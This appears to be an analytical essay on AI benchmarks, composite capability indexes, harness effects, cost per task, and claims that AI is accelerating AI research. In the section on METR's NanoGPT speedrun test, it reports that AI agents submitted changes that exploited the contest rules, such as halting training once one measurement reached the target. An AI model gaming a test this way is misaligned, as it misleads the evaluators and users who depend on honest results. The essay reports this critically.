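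Judges also answer different questions in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In GDPval, the AI only needs to match one professional's attempt at the task. If both versions have faults, the judge can still call it a tie, even if a client might have sent both back. The professionals who judged GDPval agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, which resembles what METR found when maintainers reviewed human code. In the Remote Labor Index, the work must be good enough for a client to accept outright, so an animation that is finished except for one garbled scene fails, just as a corrupted file does.

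GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, which somebody has to work out first in most jobs, so GPT-5's score of 38.8% doesn't mean it could have taken over 38.8% of professional work. The Remote Labor Index gives no credit for a draft that a freelancer could finish in an hour, so GPT-5 could still have been useful to freelancers on the projects it failed, despite its score of 1.7%. To value such drafts, testers would need to record how long a professional takes to bring each rejected piece of work up to standard, and compare that with the time needed to do the job from scratch.

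## Ranking models by a single score

GPT-5 did fairly well on one set of professional tasks and failed nearly all of another, so a buyer comparing it with a rival has to decide which result matters more. A composite score combines many tests into one number, and its designers have already decided how much each test counts. The single number makes models easy to compare, but combining the same results differently can put a different model first.

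### When a ranking needs weights

If one model is at least as good as another on every test and better on at least one, it ranks higher however the tests are weighted. Economists call this dominance. For example, Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work through a text terminal, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.9%. Astra also beat Sol on two tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) added in September, one on long documents and one on business projects, so it ranks above Sol on those three tests under any weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did better than Astra on the business projects but worse on the other two tests, so the ranking of Fable and Astra depends on the weights.

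Suppose model A scores 90 on a coding test and 50 on a test of answering customers' questions, while model B scores 70 and 75. With equal weights, B leads by 72.5 to 70. If coding counts three times as much, A leads by 80 to 71.25. A leads whenever coding gets more than about 56% of the weight. The booking company from earlier could reasonably choose A for its programmers and B for its help desk.

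Equal weights are also a choice, because they treat a point on one test as worth a point on the other. The result then depends on how many tests of each kind the score includes. Adding a second coding test with the same results as the first would put A ahead by 76.7 to 71.7, although we would have learned nothing new about either model.

Weights can be based on the work people do. According to Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the company's indexes for single professions weight each capability by how often it appears in that field's tasks. For a law firm or a hospital, this is more defensible than equal weights, but it can give too little weight to tasks that are rare but important. For example, catching a rare drug interaction may matter more to a hospital than drafting a hundred letters.

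### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), has no weights that somebody sets by hand. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it, which estimates the ability of AI models and the difficulty of tests together:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

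Here $C_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of test $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the test's slope, or how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. On a test with a slope of 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and one a full unit above should score 88%.

This makes it possible to compare models that took different sets of tests. Suppose model X scores 80% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and model Y takes only the new test and scores 60%. X's odds of answering correctly are 4 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 4 on the new one, so they are 16 times as high on the old test. Y's odds on the new test are 1.5 to 1. If both tests have a slope of 1, Y's odds should also be 16 times as high on the old test, which gives 24 to 1, or a score of 96%.

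Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They looked for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula closest to those scores. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does stretching the scale and flattening the slopes to match. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving one test, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

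#### What one point means

Epoch AI stretched this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models, or about 0.04 of a unit on the original scale. A model one point higher is expected to score at most about one percentage point higher on WinoGrande. On a test with a slope of 5, the difference could be four or five percentage points near the middle of the range, but almost nothing near 0% or 100%.

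When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a gain of one point corresponded to a horizon about 15% longer. Epoch AI observed this relationship in past data and did not build it into the index's definition, and it may not hold for later models.

Growth in points per year doesn't directly measure usefulness. Suppose the booking company will let an agent handle refunds alone only if it gets at least 95% of them right. Under the formula, equal gains in points could take the agent from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The first two gains would help this company little, but the third would let it hand over the job. Another company, where an employee checks every refund, might benefit most from the first gain.

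The shape of the trend also depends on the units. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, a straight line on their scale. When that gain is converted to time horizons, it becomes exponential growth, doubling about every four months. Annual gains can show whether progress on these tests has sped up or slowed down, but the straight line doesn't mean that each year's models add as much value as the previous year's did.

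#### What one number leaves out

The formula assumes that each model has one level of ability across all tasks. Ho and colleagues say outright that this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. Claude models often did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. A Claude model and a Gemini model can therefore have similar ECI scores but suit different buyers. People are even harder to place on one scale. Many find abstract visual puzzles easy and can only guess at graduate-level science questions, while many models have done well on the science questions and poorly on the puzzles.

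ECI still depends partly on how tests are weighted. If somebody split one test into two similar halves, it would count roughly double in the fit. Errors in the tests, such as wrong answer keys, also affect the scores. Epoch AI notes that developers can tune models to well-known tests and report flattering results, so it runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards. Independent testing stops developers from choosing which results to report, but it doesn't help if they have tuned a model to those tests.

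### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis uses fixed weights, which makes its index simpler to calculate but harder to compare over time. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories, each worth 25%: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Cognition's FrontierCode, for instance, makes up 15% of the total, and the accuracy part of a test of factual knowledge makes up 10%.

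How a test's results are scaled also affects how much it counts, though less visibly. AA-Briefcase, the test of business projects, gives models an Elo rating, as used in chess, based partly on comparisons of one model's work with another's. To turn the rating into a score between 0 and 1, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Because the test has a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that lead's effect without changing the published weight.

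The same model can have very different scores a few months apart because the tests change often. The Decoder reports that the highest score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1, which had nine tests. By version 5.0 in October, five of those tests were gone and newer versions had replaced the other four.

| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1, June to August 2026 | Version 4.3, September 2026 |
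|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

These models didn't become less capable over the summer. Astra is three points ahead of Fable 5 on version 4.3, but comparing Fable 5's June score of 60 with Astra's September score of 53 would make Astra look much weaker. The gaps between models also changed. Artificial Analysis had Sol one point behind Fable 5 in July and has it three points behind on version 4.3.

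Even minor revisions can change the ranking of models with close scores. In August, Artificial Analysis updated one test and replaced the AI models that grade three other tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, which is more than the gap between first and third place on version 4.3.

Artificial Analysis has sensible reasons for these changes. It removed a science test called GPQA Diamond because the leading models' scores were too close to the top to tell them apart. To make gaming harder, it also raised the combined weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 45% in version 4.3. The company said it had held back earlier updates to keep the index stable while several major models came out.

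A revised index can show long-term progress only if somebody retests the old models. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, stopped using the Artificial Analysis index in November because version 5 had scores for only the newest models. It switched to ECI, which can connect old and new models through the tests they share. ECI has a milder form of the problem because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds data, which can shift earlier scores by a few points.

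### Diverse tests and stable rankings

A composite score that covers many kinds of work seems fairer than one that covers a single kind, but its ranking also tends to be less stable. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) studies this trade-off by treating models as candidates in an election and tests as voters. It calls a set of tests diverse if they rank the models differently.

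Suppose 30% of the questions on the customer-service test are broken and no model can pass them. OpenAI estimated that about the same share of tasks in SWE-bench Pro were faulty. If the broken questions are a random sample, A's score falls from 50 to 35 and B's from 75 to 52.5. B is still well ahead on that test, but with equal weights A now leads overall by 62.5 to 61.25. If B had been ahead on both tests, the broken questions could not have changed the order. The overall ranking is fragile because the tests disagree, which is also the reason for including both.

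Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids this problem, but then adding other models can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model A comes first and model B second on two tests, and they swap places on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two more models are added that do worse than both on the first two tests but fall between B and A on the third, pushing A down to fourth on that test. A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B overtakes A even though neither model's scores have changed. Zhang and Hardt relate this to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about elections which implies that no method of combining rankings can satisfy every reasonable condition.

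They then measured diversity and sensitivity to trivial changes in seven existing benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. A set of tests that all agree would rank models very reliably, but only on a narrow skill, so this finding isn't a reason for evaluators to choose one. When tests disagree, publishing the separate results beside the combined score at least shows readers why the order might change.

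A more basic question is whether the tests measure the right thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found frequent weaknesses in how their makers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored the results. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Without a margin of error, readers can't tell whether a one-point lead is a real difference. Combining many such benchmarks can cancel out some random error, but it can't correct a vague definition that they share.

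### The setup is part of the score

The same model can also get very different results on one test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A harness is the software that shows the model the game and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

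| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Changing the harness mattered more than raising the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than it did with maximum effort and without those features.

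TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's result came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%. In July, before Astra's release, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that keeping earlier reasoning and compressing conversations greatly helped Sol. Astra is clearly better at these games, but some of the gap between 99.9% and 7.8% comes from the new harness rather than the new model.

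Which score is more useful depends on the question. ARC Prize publishes both and treats the Standard harness score as the like-for-like comparison between companies. The other score is more relevant to someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's features. Even a shared harness may not suit every model equally, because a model trained to rely on stored reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning.

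Composite rankings also depend on choices about how models are tested. Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback", so the score is for the two models combined. Epoch AI's index combines results from its own tests with outside results, which may come from tests that used different software for different models.

### Price per token and price per task

Models with the same score can differ widely in cost. On version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, Astra and Fable 5.1 both score 53, but the average task costs $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis still places both among the models that no other model beats on score and cost together. Fable 5.1's unrounded score must therefore be slightly higher, so a buyer would pay more than twice as much per task for a lead of less than one point.

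Companies usually charge by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. The price per token is a poor guide to the price of a job, because models use different numbers of tokens. A job costs $1 on a model priced at $10 per million tokens if it takes 100,000 tokens, but $2 on a model priced at $5 per million if it takes 400,000. ARC-AGI-3 results show a similar effect within one model: the Standard run with no reasoning effort cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort. Presumably, better planning saved enough moves to more than offset the cost of the extra reasoning.

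Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on whether a buyer needs a fixed score or always wants the best model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, but also noted that much of the progress at the top had come from more costly models. The Artificial Analysis figures for 2026 fit both findings. In July, two new models reached a score of 51 for $0.21 and $0.26 per task, when the cheapest model at that level a week earlier had cost $0.32. But the leading model in June cost $3.25 per task, and one of the two leaders in September cost $7.63. The September tasks were different and harder, so the difference between those two figures doesn't measure a price rise, but it is a reason to doubt that a company that always buys the best model will see its bill fall.

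Artificial Analysis calculates these figures by dividing the total cost by all the tasks in its index, including those the model fails, so they aren't costs per completed task. Suppose one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, while another costs $1.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. If failures cost nothing else, a success costs $2 with the first and $1.67 with the second. If an employee also spends $5 worth of time checking each attempt, a success costs $12 with the first and about $7.20 with the second. Most of that difference comes from the checking time, which token prices don't include.

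### The case for composites

Despite these problems, a good composite is often more informative than any single test, partly because averaging reduces noise. If nine equally weighted tests are each off by about three points, and their errors are unrelated, their average will be off by about one point. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the tests share, such as those from training a model for benchmarks in general.

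Composites are also less affected by saturation. Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Very hard tests, meanwhile, can't distinguish between weaker models. As Ho and colleagues point out, OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. A composite can connect easy and hard tests through the models that took both, which gives a longer record than either kind of test alone.

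The best argument for a single score is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with a median of 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of one ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Epoch AI's figures show good convergent validity but weaker discriminant validity, because tests correlate almost as strongly across categories as within them.

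Part of this agreement may come from including both old and new models in the comparison. Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size and reading ability are strongly correlated because older children have bigger feet and read better, but shoe size won't identify the best reader in a class of ten-year-olds. Similarly, a composite score may separate a 2023 model from a 2026 one very well and still be a weak guide to which of this month's leading models is best at a particular job.

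Ho and colleagues also tested whether their composite could predict something outside the data it came from. They used about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon to relate ability to horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The composite explained 85% of the variation in log horizons ($R^2 = 0.85$). The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, although a few did better than the composite on small samples. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon. These results are evidence that the composite captures something general, but time horizons also come from tasks with automatic checks, so the results don't show that the composite predicts how people will judge the work.

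#### Claims of progress they support

Composite scores support the claim that models have improved greatly across a broad range of tests. In Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data, the highest ECI rises from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That 52-point rise is 2.6 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it is hard to think of reasonable weights that would rank GPT-4 above Claude Fable 5.2.

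There is moderate evidence that progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year on their scale before about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. However, their method detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none. METR's time horizons also seemed to grow faster from about 2024, which makes the result more credible, but both trends could partly reflect developers' greater attention to tasks that computers can check.

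A lead of one or two points among current models is much weaker evidence, especially if their strengths differ. The booking company can't tell from a shared score of 53 whether Astra or Fable 5.1 would do its work better. It would learn more by giving both models the same 50 tickets from its backlog and recording how many results its engineers accept, how long they spend checking and what the whole job costs.

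## Claims that AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic and OpenAI use their own models to help build the next ones. If that makes the work faster, models could improve faster too, so people follow these companies' productivity figures much more closely than other companies'. Most of the figures are counts of code, staff polls and ratings of how much of the work AI does, and outsiders can check very few of them. Some tests use a fixed target or an outside judge, and their results are more mixed.

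### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Claude Code became available in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. It climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

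Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for how many lines they write. The word "typical" is also a little misleading because, as Kwa points out, the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. A few very heavy users of agents could therefore account for much of the rise.

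In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's early-2025 trial showed that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Polling more people addresses the sample size, but it doesn't help if most respondents err in the same direction.

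Anthropic also describes work that nobody would have done without Claude. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but that figure overstates the gain because nobody would have spent those years on it. The fall in errors is better evidence of value because it is an outcome, though its value depends on how often those errors caused problems.

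### A share of authorship is not a speed

If an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day and Claude now writes 90 of them, Claude's share is 90% but the amount of code is the same. The engineer saves time only if directing and checking Claude is quicker than writing those 90 lines. If the engineer still writes 100 lines and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is also 90%, but there is ten times as much code. Those 900 lines might be a useful feature or a set of charts that nobody opens. The same share can therefore accompany a large gain, no gain or a loss.

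The share of code written by AI depends on which code is counted. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that AI was writing about 50% of the merged code across the company. The share was probably closer to 90% if one includes all code that was of any use, such as scripts run only once.

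Both figures could be right. If AI wrote half of 1,000 merged lines and all of another 4,000 lines of one-off scripts, it would have written 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code (4,500 of 5,000 lines). Redwood Research relied partly on private conversations with employees, so readers can't verify the 50%. But the explanation fits Anthropic's statement in June that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the figure of more than 80% covers only lines merged to production.

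Redwood Research guesses that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. A reader objected that this would require the quality of merged code to have collapsed, and expected productivity to rise by a factor of at least four. But if Claude types lines that people would otherwise have typed, its share can go from zero to 90% while the quality and quantity of code stay the same.

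The share of code that AI writes can be checked against the growth in total code. If engineers merge $M$ times as much code as before and AI writes a share $s$ of it, the rest amounts to $(1-s)M$ times the old total. With $s = 0.8$ and $M = 8$, that is 1.6. The code that Anthropic does not credit to Claude would then have grown by 60% per engineer since 2024, even though many engineers had more or less stopped typing code. This is probably because, as Anthropic explains in a footnote, its method misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that other programs generate. Claude's true share is therefore probably higher, but the eightfold total also includes lines that neither Claude nor an engineer wrote.

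### From eight times the code to twice the research

In July 2026, Kwa tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for research, using a measure called "serial researcher uplift". An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher work twice as fast at everything. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

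The calculation assumes that new lines of code are as good and as concise as old ones. It also assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI doesn't help with the other half, and that they divide their time sensibly. Under these assumptions, eight times as much code gives the uplift of about 2.8 mentioned earlier, almost regardless of the elasticity of substitution.

The elasticity matters so little because of a coincidence in the numbers. If $M$ is the factor by which code has risen, $\beta$ the share of time that went on coding before AI and $\sigma$ the elasticity, then moving the elasticity away from 1 changes the uplift $U$ by roughly

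$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The bracket is zero when $M$ equals $e^2$, or about 7.4, and only 0.08 when $M$ is 8. An eightfold increase in code could mean that AI has sped up coding enormously but extra code soon loses its value, or that the speedup is modest and extra code stays valuable. Near $M = 8$, both explanations give about the same uplift.

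#### Testing the assumptions

The assumption of equal quality and verbosity is the weakest. Correcting for padding by Kwa's factor of 1.83, and for AI's larger effect on low-stakes code, lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa replies that padding can't explain most of the recent growth, because code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times. This is a fair point about the later rise, but if all of the first 2.5-fold increase were padding, the real increase would be 3.2-fold, and the simplest version of the model would give an uplift of about 1.8.

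Some of the new code may also go into lower-value "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between all the tasks in a project. The production function already includes diminishing returns to code, so a further discount is justified only if people write more of this lower-value code than the model predicts.

Other assumptions raise the estimate. If AI also makes the non-coding half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the uplift rises from 2.8 to 3.2. AI probably gives researchers at least some help with reading, writing or planning.

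The 50% figure for coding time is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa were reasonable, and the estimated uplift depends heavily on it. The table uses the simplest version of the model, in which uplift is $M^\beta$, and shows how uplift changes with coding time and with the amount of code that remains after a correction.

| Increase in code after correction | 30% of time on coding before AI | 50% | 70% |
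|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times (no correction) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 4.4 times (padding of 1.83) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 2.7 times (padding of 1.5, and half the rest worthless) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The estimate is robust to the elasticity, but not to these two inputs. Anthropic could measure both from its own records.

The last row is based on a comment by METR's Nate Rush, which Kwa includes with the note. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as verbose and that there might be about twice as much code as is worth having. That would leave "closer to 2.5x more real code", and the argument would fail. Rush agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but objects to changing one's mind this much because of one metric. He is also less comfortable with who counts as a contributor, since salespeople who start merging small scripts would change the average. Rush seems right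 that the number isn't enough on its own to support the conclusion, although the poll and the flat four years before 2025 both make a large gain more believable.

### The pace of research as a whole

Anthropic has made a more modest claim about the speed of its own research. As Kwa notes, in the system card it published with the Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the company put AI's effect "well short of" a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. It said the acceleration was mainly in engineering and less in research judgment.

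This can be true even if researchers are more than twice as productive, because progress also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{pace of R\&D} = (\text{labour uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{increase in computing power})^{0.45}$$

With computing power held fixed, making researchers 2.83 times as productive makes research only 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires a productivity uplift of about 3.5. The exponents used to calculate these figures are guesses, and Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its own estimate. Still, a company can merge eight times as much code and have researchers who are 2.8 times as productive while its research speeds up by less than a factor of two, and all three figures can be correct.

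#### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a measure that doesn't count code. The R&D Automation Index rates research and engineering work on Epoch AI's scale from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, "collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at AL3 or above, but none was fully autonomous.

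The index has the advantage of covering work that never becomes a commit, but it still measures shares of work, so the same score can correspond to different speedups. These examples assume that the percentages refer to time spent before AI. If the work that Claude leads now takes people no time and nothing else has changed, research is 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If led work takes a tenth of the old time, collaborative work takes half and the remaining 10% hasn't changed, research is about 2.2 times as fast.

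Part of the jump from 1% to 26% may also come from where the scale separates directing an agent from supervising it. An engineer who checks on an agent every hour is arguably directing it closely, while one who checks twice a day is supervising. If many engineers switched from hourly to twice-daily checks over the summer, the share of AI-led work would rise steeply even if what Claude could do changed only slightly. Anthropic used its own models to decide which description fit. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the evidence came from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index, and they could rate a sample of the same tasks themselves.

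OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the system, so the time it saves depends on how much direction it needs. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the "intern" label marks a threshold more than a recent acceleration.

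### Forty-five times the code

The code figures have since grown much larger. On October 26, Anthropic filed its prospectus for selling shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September, and that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

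If this is the same measure as in June, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, after rising about 40% in the quarter before. The increase might be real, since Anthropic released stronger models over the summer, but it might also reflect a different way of counting. The June figure was for merged code, while the new one is for code "contributed". Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code reaches production without human changes.

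The earlier check gives an odder result here. If the amount of code per engineer is 45 times its 2024 level and Claude writes 90% of it, the remaining 10% is 4.5 times what each engineer contributed in 2024. For the remainder to be no larger than in 2024, Claude would have to write almost 98% of the code, which "more than 90%" allows. Otherwise, a lot of the code must be neither written by Claude nor typed by people, or the two figures count different things.

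Kwa's method doesn't support the number either, because its estimates no longer happen to be similar across elasticities. At $M = 45$, still with half of the time on coding, the formulas give an uplift of 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at an elasticity of 1 and 12.2 at an elasticity of 2. Even the lowest estimate requires coding to have become about 550 times as fast and to take up only 4% of the working day. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 6.7 would mean that coding agents alone had made research nearly three times as fast. Anthropic may have sped up that much since April, but a line count is not enough evidence for so large a claim.

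Anthropic's use of Claude has grown even faster than its code output. Business Standard reports that the value of this usage, at the prices Anthropic charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September and has exceeded the monthly cost of staff, excluding stock-based pay, since April. Code per engineer rose about eightfold between the first and third quarters. Even if all of the company's fivefold growth in staff since 2024 had come in those same months, total code would have risen about 44-fold. The periods don't match exactly, and agents do many other things, such as running experiments. But these figures suggest that each line of code uses far more tokens than it did in January, much as each pull request did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

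Anthropic has reasons to want the figures to look impressive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a business plan built around recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic also sells the coding agent whose work it is counting. But a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so the figures were probably prepared more carefully than a remark in an interview. According to Infobae, the prospectus warns that nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating metrics.

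Investors may prefer Anthropic's revenue per employee, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives as $6.6 million in the last 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before. This figure measures an outcome, and for shareholders it comes close to measuring value. But revenue also depends on the large amount of computing power that went into the models customers pay for, so the figure doesn't show how much AI helped Anthropic's researchers.

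### Tests with a fixed target

Tests are easier to interpret when somebody sets the goal beforehand and measures how close the AI gets. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't carry over to real training.

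The same article describes a harder test of judgment. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. This shows improvement between models, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because the researcher had chosen badly in all 129 cases. On 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

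#### What a 1% speedup costs

The target in METR (2026) was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy on fixed hardware in as little time as possible. Since May 2024, many contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements have already been made.

METR's measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record. METR settled on about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% of speedup. It then let six models work alone from the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 per run on tokens and computing.

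| Model | Speedup that held up when METR re-ran it | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would buy a speedup of 4%. The agents found their improvements early and then largely ran out of ideas. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came only from picking out lucky runs, so a count of the improvements the agents reported would have credited them with gains that weren't real.

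METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's, or speedups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. Some rejected changes exploited the rules, for example by stopping the training as soon as a single measurement reached the target. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's rewrite of the data loader the "coolest one" but described most of the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

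The dollar figures depend heavily on how much people must spend to get a 1% speedup, which is uncertain. If they need only $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR probably underestimated the human cost, because it left out most of the time people spend thinking between attempts. One contributor put that thinking time at around 500 hours over a year, while METR's estimate for all contributors over two years is 1,650 hours. The test also didn't measure people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it.

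The models in that test are already old. METR didn't include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes. In October, *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on research tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people and cost less, counting tokens, computing and salaries at $119 an hour. The two cost curves didn't cross within the budgets tested, so the model has no expenditure horizon on those tasks.

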